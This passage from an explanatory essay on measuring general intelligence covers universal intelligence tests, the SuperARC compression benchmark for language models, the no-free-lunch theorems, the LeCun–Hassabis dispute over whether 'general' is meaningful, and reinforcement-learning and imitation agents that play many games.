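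People earned an average reward of 0.237, and Q-learning earned 0.259. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove they performed equally well. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.07 on the difference, so people could be anywhere from about 0.05 ahead to about 0.09 behind. Both tended to earn lower rewards in more complex environments, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. The complexity measure accounts for only about 7% of the variation in people's results.

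One could accept the result, which fits Legg and Hutter's guess about the human brain. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues instead decided that the test wasn't general enough, writing that "we do not consider Q-learning very intelligent". Their judgement is hard to fault, since the same twenty people could also drive, argue and teach, while Q-learning could do nothing else until someone connected it to another task. But that judgement didn't come from the theory. Theory-based measures were meant to avoid using people as the standard, and the researchers rejected a version of one because people didn't score highest.

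Some of the result may come from the set-up. Before the trial, the researchers tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, each for 1,000 sessions in random environments, and the people had no comparable practice. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) adds that the environments were small enough for Q-learning to track every situation in its table. Good and Evil also ignored the subject's actions, so social skill didn't help. The seven environments were unrelated, so people couldn't build on what they had learned.

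Larger environments and longer sessions would not necessarily have helped the people, because they already found some of the more complex patterns very difficult and Q-learning improves with more moves. The 2011 article therefore attributes the problem mainly to how the environments were chosen. Weights that favour short programs mostly produce simple patterns, and the team thought they ruled out rich interaction even in the complex cases.

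### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness suspected that the trial's environments had the kind of simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. Their own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), follows the universal intelligence formula more closely and avoids calculating complexity. They generated programs by choosing symbols at random until a program ended. This method produces short programs more often than long ones, in the proportion the theory requires, so an agent's average reward over the sample is an estimate of its score. It also saves a lot of computation, since finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test had meant running more than two trillion programs.

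Legg and Veness used BF, a miniature programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. On each turn the program reads the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They also ran every program twice, with the rewards reversed the second time, so that acting at random would score 0.

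They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs. After 100,000 turns per program, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Basic Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | A more general form of Q-learning |
| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
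| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

Legg and Veness had expected this ranking. It stayed much the same when they varied the number of symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation. MC-AIXI also scored higher when it spent more effort on planning. But it lost its advantage in shorter trials because it learns slowly, and their first attempts to fix this failed.

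The result addresses the fear that any usable version of universal intelligence would produce nonsense. It is weaker evidence on whether rankings depend on the reference computer, because every variation used the same small language. Legg and Veness call it one data point, though they take some hope from BF being the first reference computer they tried. They also concede that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. All six agents belong to the same narrow family, and no people took the test, so the results don't show how people would compare. Legg and Veness found many of the programs "quite incomprehensible" once they were 30 symbols long.

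### SuperARC

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues applied the theory to language models in *SuperARC* (Nature Communications, 2026), a test named after the ARC-AGI puzzles. They object to human-centred questions as circular, because people define intelligence by what people do well. Their more practical objection is that language models learn from human writing, so a test that asks for the answer a person would give becomes easier to pass by memory as the training data grows. A fixed set of questions can also leak into that data, and if the answers need a judge, the judge's opinions affect the score.

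They propose to test compression instead. On their account, a system has understood some data if it can find a short program that reproduces the data exactly and also predicts what comes next. They compare this to physics, where Newton's laws compressed the movements of the planets very successfully, but Mercury's orbit needed a stream of corrections. General relativity explained both the old observations and Mercury's orbit in a more compact form.

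In one experiment, three forecasting models had to predict the last digit of strings of 0s and 1s. On strings with a simple underlying structure, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing. In another, ChatGPT wrote programs in seven languages to produce given number sequences, and the great majority of its correct programs simply printed the sequence. Other chatbots had to find as many different formulas or Python scripts as they could for each sequence, and their accuracy fell as the sequences became more complex.

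The headline results come from a further test, in which each model had to find a formula for each of 100 short binary sequences. The researchers sorted the answers into four classes. A wrong answer earns nothing. A copy of the sequence is correct but shows no understanding, and a list of the positions where the 1s occur shows very little. Any other correct formula counts in full. The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

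Here ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of full formulas, position lists and copies. Each δ is a compression factor between 0 and 1 that increases as the answers become simpler relative to the sequences. A model that copies everything can't score above 0.01, and one that lists positions can't score above 0.1.

| System | Full formulas | Position lists | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
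| CTM/BDM (the researchers' method) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

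Fifteen of the 28 language models scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have got worse at basic reasoning while improving on human-centred tests. *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (King's College London, 2025), which announced an earlier version of the work, quotes Gary Marcus as saying the results fit what he had argued for years.

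The zeros are strange, though, because GPT-4o mini copied all 100 sequences correctly while the larger GPT-4o got all 100 wrong. GPT-4o can presumably copy a short string of digits, so it more likely attempted formulas and made mistakes, which the scoring punishes more than not trying. The same may be true of GPT-5.2 and the other recent models. If so, the fall from 0.008 to 0 reflects a change in how models answer and is weak evidence about their ability.

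The scores also depend on the choice of sequences. They rose considerably when the researchers included sequences of whole numbers, but the researchers left these out of the main ranking because they believed the models were remembering familiar sequences. This is a reasonable suspicion about the prime numbers, but leaving out the material on which models do better also guarantees a lower score. Short binary strings are a problem too, because they leave little to compress. Claude 3.5's six full formulas had a lower compression factor than GPT-4o mini's copies, so by the test's own measure they were more complex than the sequences they produced. The theory also implies that the best program for a string with no pattern is one that prints it, yet the test gives a printed answer at most a hundredth of a point.

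The newest models in the table date from late 2025. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues promise to keep a public table up to date, but no scores for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026 appear to have come out. For now, the SuperARC results cover only an earlier generation of systems, most of which would also have done badly on the puzzle games that Astra has since nearly mastered.

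### Is SuperARC neutral?

The winning method has two parts. The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) runs a huge number of tiny programs in advance and records which short strings they produce. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) cuts a longer string into blocks, looks up each block in CTM's table and adds the results together. This table gives the method an obvious advantage at finding small programs for short binary strings. The test also uses BDM to measure the complexity of the sequences and to supply the compression factor in every score, including the winning method's.

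The researchers openly write that the method excels "by design", and they list it in the same row as AIXI, which nobody can run. Its perfect score is therefore better read as a theoretical ceiling than as a test result. King's College London says that the senior author, Hector Zenil, founded a company that applies "superintelligence" to healthcare, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

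In their defence, a test derived from a theory will favour whatever the theory says is best, as universal intelligence favours AIXI. Legg and Veness had also helped to develop the top two agents in their test. But MC-AIXI had to learn each environment to do well, and it lost its advantage in shorter trials. The zero scores in SuperARC don't depend on BDM either, because anyone can run a formula and see whether it reproduces the sequence. SuperARC's researchers also acknowledge that BDM's estimates vary with block size, but argue that the models failed too badly for this to matter.

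A more serious difficulty is that CTM/BDM, the method with the perfect score, is a narrow system that can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, yet it outscored 28 broader systems. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at their test without common sense or social intelligence, as their own method does. They also report no human scores on the sequences and don't necessarily expect people to do well, so a score of zero can't show that a language model is less general than a person.

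Their prediction about the future of AI is even harder to test. They hold that models can progress further only in combination with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and programs. But they count document retrieval, agent software and even the ability to hold more text in memory as steps in that direction, so almost any improvement in current systems would confirm their prediction.

### One scale for people, animals and machines

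Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues wanted to measure people, animals and machines on one scale, and in 2011 they suggested the name "universal psychometrics" for this field. They thought existing tests worked only because each suited one population. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) rejected chess and the quiz show Jeopardy! as measures of machine intelligence because such tasks are too specific, however complex. IQ tests also fail outside the population they were made for, since even a bright small child would do badly on them.

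Under their plan, every subject would face the same environments through an interface that suited it. Machines would receive numbers as rewards, and apes would receive fruit, with two pieces for a high reward, one for a middling reward and none for a low one. To make the environments fair, the team used cells with arbitrary connections instead of an ordinary grid, because people and many other animals have a built-in sense of direction, and a programmer could easily give a machine one.

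The trial with Q-learning was the first real attempt to put people and machines on such a scale, and the team accepted that it had failed to place them correctly. They found that measurement became harder and less accurate as the subjects became more varied, and in 2012 they still regarded it as an open question whether a universal test was possible. (Hernández-Orallo's later work on language models instead rates tasks by how much of each ability they demand.)

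The main objection to all these tests is that random environments don't resemble anything people care about. Legg and Veness's inspection of their programs supports this, since they found the shortest ones dull and couldn't make sense of many of the longer ones. One reply is that strangeness is an advantage, because nobody can have prepared for a task that a computer has just invented. But this helps only if success at strange tasks goes with success at useful ones. People did no better than Q-learning at following Good around a few cells, which suggests that one doesn't always come with the other.

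The alternative is to make the environments more like the world. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted to give more weight to environments where knowledge builds up and other agents respond to the subject. Legg and Veness considered a reference computer with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, and ultimately one that simulates reality closely enough that each challenge comes up as often as it does in life. Such a computer would be far harder to build, and someone would have to decide which parts of life to include. People would presumably beat Q-learning easily in a simulated kitchen, but they already have years of experience with kitchens. No one could tell from the score alone how much of their success came from that experience and how much from the ability to learn.

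## The argument that human intelligence is itself specialised

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued that people seem generally intelligent only because they judge themselves on tasks that suit people. People would do well in a simulated kitchen, for example, partly because people designed kitchens for themselves. If LeCun is right, a machine's failure on a test of human skills is weak evidence about whether the machine is general, because the test covers only what one species is good at.

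LeCun has some good examples on his side, such as chess. He also appeals to a piece of mathematics known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two algorithms that search for the best value of an unknown function, such as the lowest cost of a design, perform equally well when averaged over every possible function. On this average, random search does as well as any clever method, and walking downhill is as good a way to find a summit as walking uphill. Wolpert had published a similar theorem about learning from examples in 1996, and the earlier theorem is easy to check in a very small case.

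Suppose there are three inputs, a, b and c, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, which gives eight possible rules. Three learners see the values at a and b and have to guess the value at c. The first assumes the values are constant or alternating, so it guesses that c has the same value as a. The second guesses the opposite of a. The third always guesses 0.

| a (seen) | b (seen) | c (hidden) | Pattern-seeker | Contrarian | Always 0 |
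|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Right out of 8 | | | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No other learner could do better. Whatever the values at a and b, exactly two rules fit them, one with 0 at c and one with 1, so every guess is right for one rule and wrong for the other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a larger example, in which the unseen value can be any of 19 numbers. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and an equal number of them give each answer.

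The result depends on counting all the rules equally, which guarantees that the values at a and b carry no information about c. If only the constant and alternating rules (000, 111, 010 and 101) occurred, the pattern-seeker would always be right and the contrarian always wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is only about the average over all eight rules.

Wolpert and Macready agree that no real class of problems gives every function equal weight. But they add that structure alone is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another, because someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. In the small example, a world that contained only the other four rules would be just as orderly, but the contrarian would always be right. They also warn against generalising from an algorithm's results on a few sample problems, and that warning applies to any benchmark.

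François Chollet, who created the puzzles behind ARC Prize, cited the theorem in 2017 as proof that "general" intelligence doesn't exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that in the real world the future is related to the past. It also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it in arguments about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

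That reply is correct, but it doesn't address Wolpert and Macready's qualification. A general learner needs real problems to share structure it can exploit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this shared structure is simplicity. Real datasets compress well, whereas almost all randomly generated data is incompressible and useless to any learner.

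In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into small images, with the columns as pixels, and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The design of those networks relies on neighbouring pixels being related, which makes no sense for the columns of a table. The networks still predicted well, and the simplicity of the solutions they found accounted for almost all of their success. Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the sequences became more complex. Even untrained language models with random weights gave higher probabilities to simple sequences.

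This is good evidence that one learning algorithm can be reused across many fields, although each table still needed its own training run. A preference for simplicity also does not make every simple problem learnable. Goldblum and colleagues cite work in which transformers, the networks behind most language models, failed at simple problems with a recursive structure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) goes further and claims that a learner which favours short programs needs only for the world to have some kind of structure. But which programs are short depends on the reference computer, so this learner also makes a mild assumption about the world.

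A second no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns the worst case instead of the average, guarantees that any learner will fail on some task if it has seen too few examples relative to the number of possible inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that this theorem fails when the inputs are known to be concentrated in a small part of the possible inputs. It then proves a replacement for that case, so this concentration reduces how much data a learner needs but doesn't remove the need for data.

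### LeCun's case

Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His simplest evidence was that "we suck" at chess, because a player has to explore a branching tree of moves and human memory can't hold enough of it. Sullivan's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* reports that LeCun also said calculators beat people at arithmetic and many animals outperform them at some tasks. He thinks people overlook their limits because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve.

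His examples don't fit that explanation very well. People can easily imagine better chess than they can play, and they built the machines that play it. The examples also mostly concern level of skill rather than range, since someone who loses to a cheap chess computer can still play chess and many other games.

LeCun also referred to "lots of mathematical arguments", which do concern breadth. He had given one on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, one eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 images. A visual task such as spotting a cat assigns "yes" or "no" to every image, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, there can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, and together they could perform only a vanishingly small share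 of the tasks. LeCun concluded that "we are ridiculously specialized".

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to any physical object. Nearly all of those tasks are random lists of yeses and noes, and storing one would take about 10^301,030 bits, while the universe has only around 10^80 atoms. By this count a person, a pocket calculator and every computer anyone could ever build are all extremely specialised. The count therefore can't distinguish a general system from a narrow one, which is what people want the word "general" to do.

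LeCun supports the argument better with a thought experiment from the same conversation. Suppose a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information, but signals from points close together in the world would now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. LeCun predicts that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

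Unlike the random lists, this task could be learned by a machine. A network with no built-in assumption about which pixels are neighbours would learn the scrambled images as easily as ordinary ones. If LeCun's prediction is right, human vision is specialised for a world in which nearby things belong together. Goldblum and colleagues' networks had much the same assumption built in and still coped with tabular data that violated it. This gives some reason to think the child would learn more than LeCun expects, although predicting airline delays is far easier than seeing.

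LeCun also raised the possibility that the motion of molecules in a gas, which people experience only as heat, might contain strong structure that they aren't wired to perceive. If so, it would be an example of the unnoticed blind spots his argument depends on.

### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success across all computable environments. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it is learning. He considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares such a system to a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure written as exact steps. Hassabis regards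 both human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

The ability to express any computation is a very low bar. BF, the eight-symbol language that Legg and Veness used for their test, meets it, and nobody thinks BF is intelligent. Hassabis also requires the ability to learn, which is more demanding, but a program that blindly tried one rule after another could learn any finite task if it had unlimited time and data.

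LeCun's reply is about efficiency. In their February 2026 paper, he, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but argue that even if they were, people could handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. Someone with endless paper could in principle work out a perfect game of chess by hand, but no real game lasts long enough. The argument seems right for judging real people and machines, since none of them has unlimited time.

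Hassabis has a stronger argument that doesn't need Turing machines. He finds it less interesting that people play chess imperfectly than that they invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution, and aircraft design is hard to fit into that description. (It did take many people several generations, with the help of writing, so it is evidence about human societies as much as about any one brain.)

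Neither man was arguing that current AI systems were general. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January, before Astra, that Hassabis considered them "nowhere near" human-level AGI. At Google's I/O conference later in the year, he said AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* pointed out, in response to a similar prediction by LeCun, that most people would call such a machine AGI.

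### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In their February paper, Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a different goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). They begin by asking whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess. He is superb compared with other people but bad compared with programs that are no longer particularly difficult to write. They conclude that calling him good reflects a human bias.

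The example of Carlsen is a good argument against treating the best human performance as a ceiling, but it does little to show that people are narrow, because he could have learned many things other than chess.

An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills instead of testing skills one at a time, because the list of possible skills is endless. They also expect progress to come from collections of specialised systems, since a system that both predicts the shapes of proteins and folds laundry is unlikely to predict those shapes better than a system built only for that. Their example of a specialised system is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

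They support this with the no-free-lunch theorem and the finite-resources argument they also use against universal intelligence. That argument is much weaker for a long but finite list of overlapping tasks, because learning one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks helps when they share structure and can hurt when they compete. Goldblum and colleagues think that shared structure is common, and point out that one kind of network has replaced many of the specialised programs that researchers once wrote for images, text and tables.

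Speed of adaptation is a less neutral measure than it appears, because the result depends on when timing begins. LeCun told Fridman that most people learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours, and that they can do it so quickly because they have understood since infancy how objects move and fall. Timed from birth instead of the first lesson, they take most of two decades. The same problem arises with a language model that picks up an unfamiliar programming language in minutes after training on an enormous amount of code. Chollet's later measure, skill-acquisition efficiency, accounts for prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues describe their definition as closest to his, but their stated metric is speed alone.

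The measure also needs a list of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside the human domain to those with "utility", to exclude an infinite number of useless ones. They admit that they haven't defined utility, mention economic value and societal agreement as options, and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument. But the choice matters more than that because, by the theorem they rely on, no learner outperforms any other on average across all possible tasks. A ranking by speed of adaptation is therefore meaningful only once someone has decided which tasks count.

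Both options they mention depend on what people value, so this part of the definition still relies on human interests, but those are different from human abilities. Nobody can work out a protein's shape in their head, but many people need medicines that depend on it, and a definition that includes such tasks is an improvement on one that only lists human skills. The other half of the SAI definition uses human abilities to set both the range of tasks ("any task humans can do") and the standard. A system that couldn't learn ordinary human skills would not qualify as SAI, so a test of those skills is informative even on LeCun's preferred definition, provided that the test gives the system a chance to learn.

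### Relative, but not useless

One of the two conclusions in LeCun's argument is that generality is always relative to some set of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) likewise argues that any claim to general learning assumes a particular distribution of tasks, even if unstated. The no-free-lunch theorems support this conclusion well.

The second conclusion, that the word "general" is therefore useless, doesn't follow from the first. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds something like this view. He calls the concept of general intelligence "meaningless", though he exempts the statistical factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests. But a general hospital doesn't treat animals, and the name still usefully distinguishes it from an eye hospital. Similarly, a person is more general than a calculator on almost any list of tasks that people would actually write. Sullivan notes that many AI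 researchers and neuroscientists defend human generality with much the same comparison.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because people who believe that humans are general will aim only to copy humans. That is a reason to state which tasks a claim of generality covers, and anyone who does so can still use the word "general". Astra's results on desktop chores and puzzle games are almost no evidence about its generality across all computable tasks. But the chores it failed do count against a claim that it is general across the work people do at a computer, however specialised people may be.

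## Learning agents that master many games

To claim that an agent is general, researchers need a list of tasks, and those in reinforcement learning have mostly taken theirs from video games. The standard list is 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats the reasons the list's creators gave for choosing it. The games are varied, and each is interesting enough to resemble something an agent might face in practice. Independent companies made them, so no experimenter could design the tasks to suit an algorithm. The games were also made to challenge and entertain people, which makes the list human-centred in the way LeCun criticises.

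The case for generality from this work is that the same training procedure makes the agent good at dozens of games. The agent starts with random weights and learns from a picture and a score, without being told what a ball, an enemy or a ladder is.

### One algorithm, a new agent for each game

Successors to the 2015 Atari agent achieved much higher average scores. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and all 57 Atari games without being given the rules. MuZero learns to predict only what it needs for planning (the next reward, a good next move and the likely outcome) and then searches through imagined moves. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules. On Atari its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0%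 and a human tester scores 100%.

Yet MuZero scored below the human tester on six of the 57 games. A huge score on one game can hide a complete failure on another, so these averages measure an agent's overall level of play much better than its breadth. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, agents of that generation often learned nothing in the games they failed. In Skiing, the player receives the penalties for missed gates only at the bottom of the hill. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player may take hundreds of actions before scoring the first point.

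Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It receives an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it keeps exploring when the game gives no reward. It trains 32 policies that differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to distant rewards, and a controller uses their recent scores to choose which one plays next.

Agent57's final scores come from 90 billion frames per game, or about 47 years of play at the console's normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in the game Alien, Agent57 averaged 3,094 points after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. The paper's own agent, MEME, averaged 41,049 after only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

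MuZero also needed some adjustment between kinds of game. Schrittwieser and colleagues had it simulate 800 continuations per search in board games and 50 in Atari, and they changed how it measured its prediction errors. DreamerV3 removed most of this tuning. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes, simulated robots and Minecraft. The researchers kept the settings fixed except for how much the agent trained on each step of experience, which they matched to each benchmark's budget. DreamerV3 equalled or beat algorithms that specialists had tuned for particular groups of tasks.

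*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) first opened its abstract with the claim that general intelligence requires solving tasks across many domains. Later versions omit that sentence. The paper's algorithm, DreamerV3, works across many domains, but it trains a separate model and policy for each task, so the agent that mines diamonds in Minecraft can't play Breakout.

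### How DreamerV3 learns inside its own model

DreamerV3 practises much of the time in a simulation that it has learned from experience. It starts by playing badly and recording what it saw, its actions and the rewards that followed. From these recordings it trains a world model, which predicts what will happen next. An encoder compresses each picture into a short code. A second network keeps a running memory of past codes and actions, which the model uses to predict the next code before the next picture arrives. The model also predicts the reward and whether the game will end. A decoder reconstructs the picture from the code and the memory, which helps preserve information about what was on the screen. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in all these predictions.

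The policy, a network called the actor, trains alongside the world model. Starting from a recorded moment, the actor picks an action, and the world model predicts the code and reward that would follow. The two continue this way for 16 steps without running the real game.

Sixteen steps are less than a second of Minecraft, so a further network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come when the imagined sequence stops. The total that the actor tries to maximise is

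$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one. The algorithm makes the actor's choices in an imagined sequence more likely when the sequence turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely when it turns out worse. A small bonus for unpredictability keeps the actor trying new actions. The actor then plays the real game without looking ahead, and the new recordings are used to improve the world model.

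Fixed settings usually fail because the numbers differ so much between tasks. One game pays a single point at a time and another pays thousands. DreamerV3 therefore compresses large values with the function

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

which turns 1 into about 0.7 and 100,000 into about 11.5. It also scales down large totals of reward but leaves small ones alone, so that it doesn't mistake noise for success in a game that hardly ever pays. Hafner and colleagues removed such techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Each turned out to be critical for some tasks and nearly irrelevant to others. Part of the algorithm's generality is thus a collection of safeguards, each against a difficulty that only some tasks have.

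Minecraft was the hardest test. To get a diamond, a player has to collect or make 12 items in the right order, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. All of the DreamerV3 agents found diamonds within 100 million steps without learning from human recordings, and none of the other algorithms in the comparison found one. (Hafner and colleagues equate 100 million steps with about 100 days of play, but their own figure of 36,000 steps per half-hour gives about 58 days.) The agents had some help. They could craft an item with a single command, blocks broke faster than usual, and a reward for each of the 12 items guided them through the sequence.

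Hafner and colleagues suggest a single world model for many domains as a future direction, so they don't present DreamerV3 as having one. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, gets diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recorded data. Dreamer 4 therefore doesn't need to practise in the real game, but the result is still limited to one game.

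### One agent for many games

Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, was a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. Unlike the Atari agents, it learned by imitation, predicting the next action in recordings of experts much as a language model predicts the next word. Most of the experts in the games were reinforcement learning agents, each trained for its own task. Hafner and colleagues point out that Gato couldn't improve by itself.

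Three later agents learned mainly from people. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes one that Google DeepMind's SIMA Team built on the company's Gemini model. *Game-TARS* (2025) presents another, from ByteDance's research group Seed, and *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a third, from a team led by Nvidia.

| Agent | Starting point | Main source of training | Range of training |
|---|---|---|---|
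| SIMA 2 | A small Gemini model | People playing, with written instructions | 7 commercial games and 3 research environments |
| Game-TARS | A model trained on images and text | People playing, many of them thinking aloud | About 500 games, over 20,000 hours |
| NitroGen | A pretrained image encoder, with no language | Public videos that show the player's controller | More than 1,000 games, 40,000 hours |

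These agents learn mainly by imitating human players, although some of the terminology comes from reinforcement learning. Game-TARS has a stage called reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes down a thought and then predicts an action. The procedure keeps the thought only if the action matches what the human player did, and it does not use the game's score. SIMA 2 comes closer to learning from reward. After its imitation training, it can practise in a new environment while one Gemini model sets it tasks and another scores its attempts. The SIMA Team presents this as a way to learn skills that no person has demonstrated, though the scorer's judgement limits how good the agent can become.

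A model trained to imitate human players can learn the shortcut of repeating the previous action. A player who is walking forward holds the same key for many frames, so more than 90% of the recorded actions in Game-TARS's data repeat the one before. A model trained in the ordinary way predicted 59% of actions correctly, but only 12% of those that differed from the previous action. The ByteDance researchers then halved the weight of each successive repeat. Overall accuracy fell to 47%, but accuracy on changes rose to 39% and the agent played better.

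Sharing one set of weights between games seems to help. When the researchers added data from other games, Game-TARS's success rate in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65%. Adding images, text and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. This fits Goldblum and colleagues' view that many tasks share structure. Game-TARS also beat agents trained only on Minecraft, which is evidence against the idea that a specialist must always win. However, the larger training runs used more data as well as more varied data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from variety alone.

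### Games the agent has never played

Magne and colleagues write that NitroGen transfers effectively to unseen games, with relative improvements of up to 52%. An improvement of that size would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%. To measure transfer, they left one game out of the training data, trained the finished model further on recordings of that game, and compared it with an identical network trained only on those recordings. The agent had therefore already trained on the "unseen" game before the test, and the figure measures how much its earlier training helped.

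The 52% was also the best of several results. It applies to combat in a three-dimensional role-playing game, after 30 hours of recordings. Navigation in the same game improved by 25%, and tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics improved by only 5%. NitroGen had evidently learned skills common to many action games, such as fighting and moving around, which helped very little with rules specific to one game.

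*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey by Luo, Li and colleagues, describes an experiment with 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. Early in training, models learned to handle the controls, which helped in almost every game. Later gains were confined to the training worlds and closely related ones. In another experiment, a small model learned two or three browser games and then attempted two new ones. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts in one new game and 24 of 30 in the other, while the alternatives completed it in at most 19 and 12. The second task was impossible in the steps allowed, so the scores of zero on it are uninformative.

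Agents trained by reward can also handle new games if their training is varied enough. In 2021, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team built XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds with simple physics, coloured objects and other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere or to stay out of an opponent's sight. The agents trained on millions of different tasks and were then tested on hand-written games kept out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agents earned some reward on every test task that a person could do. Earning some reward is a low standard, but the agents met it using the same weights for every game and without practising the test games.

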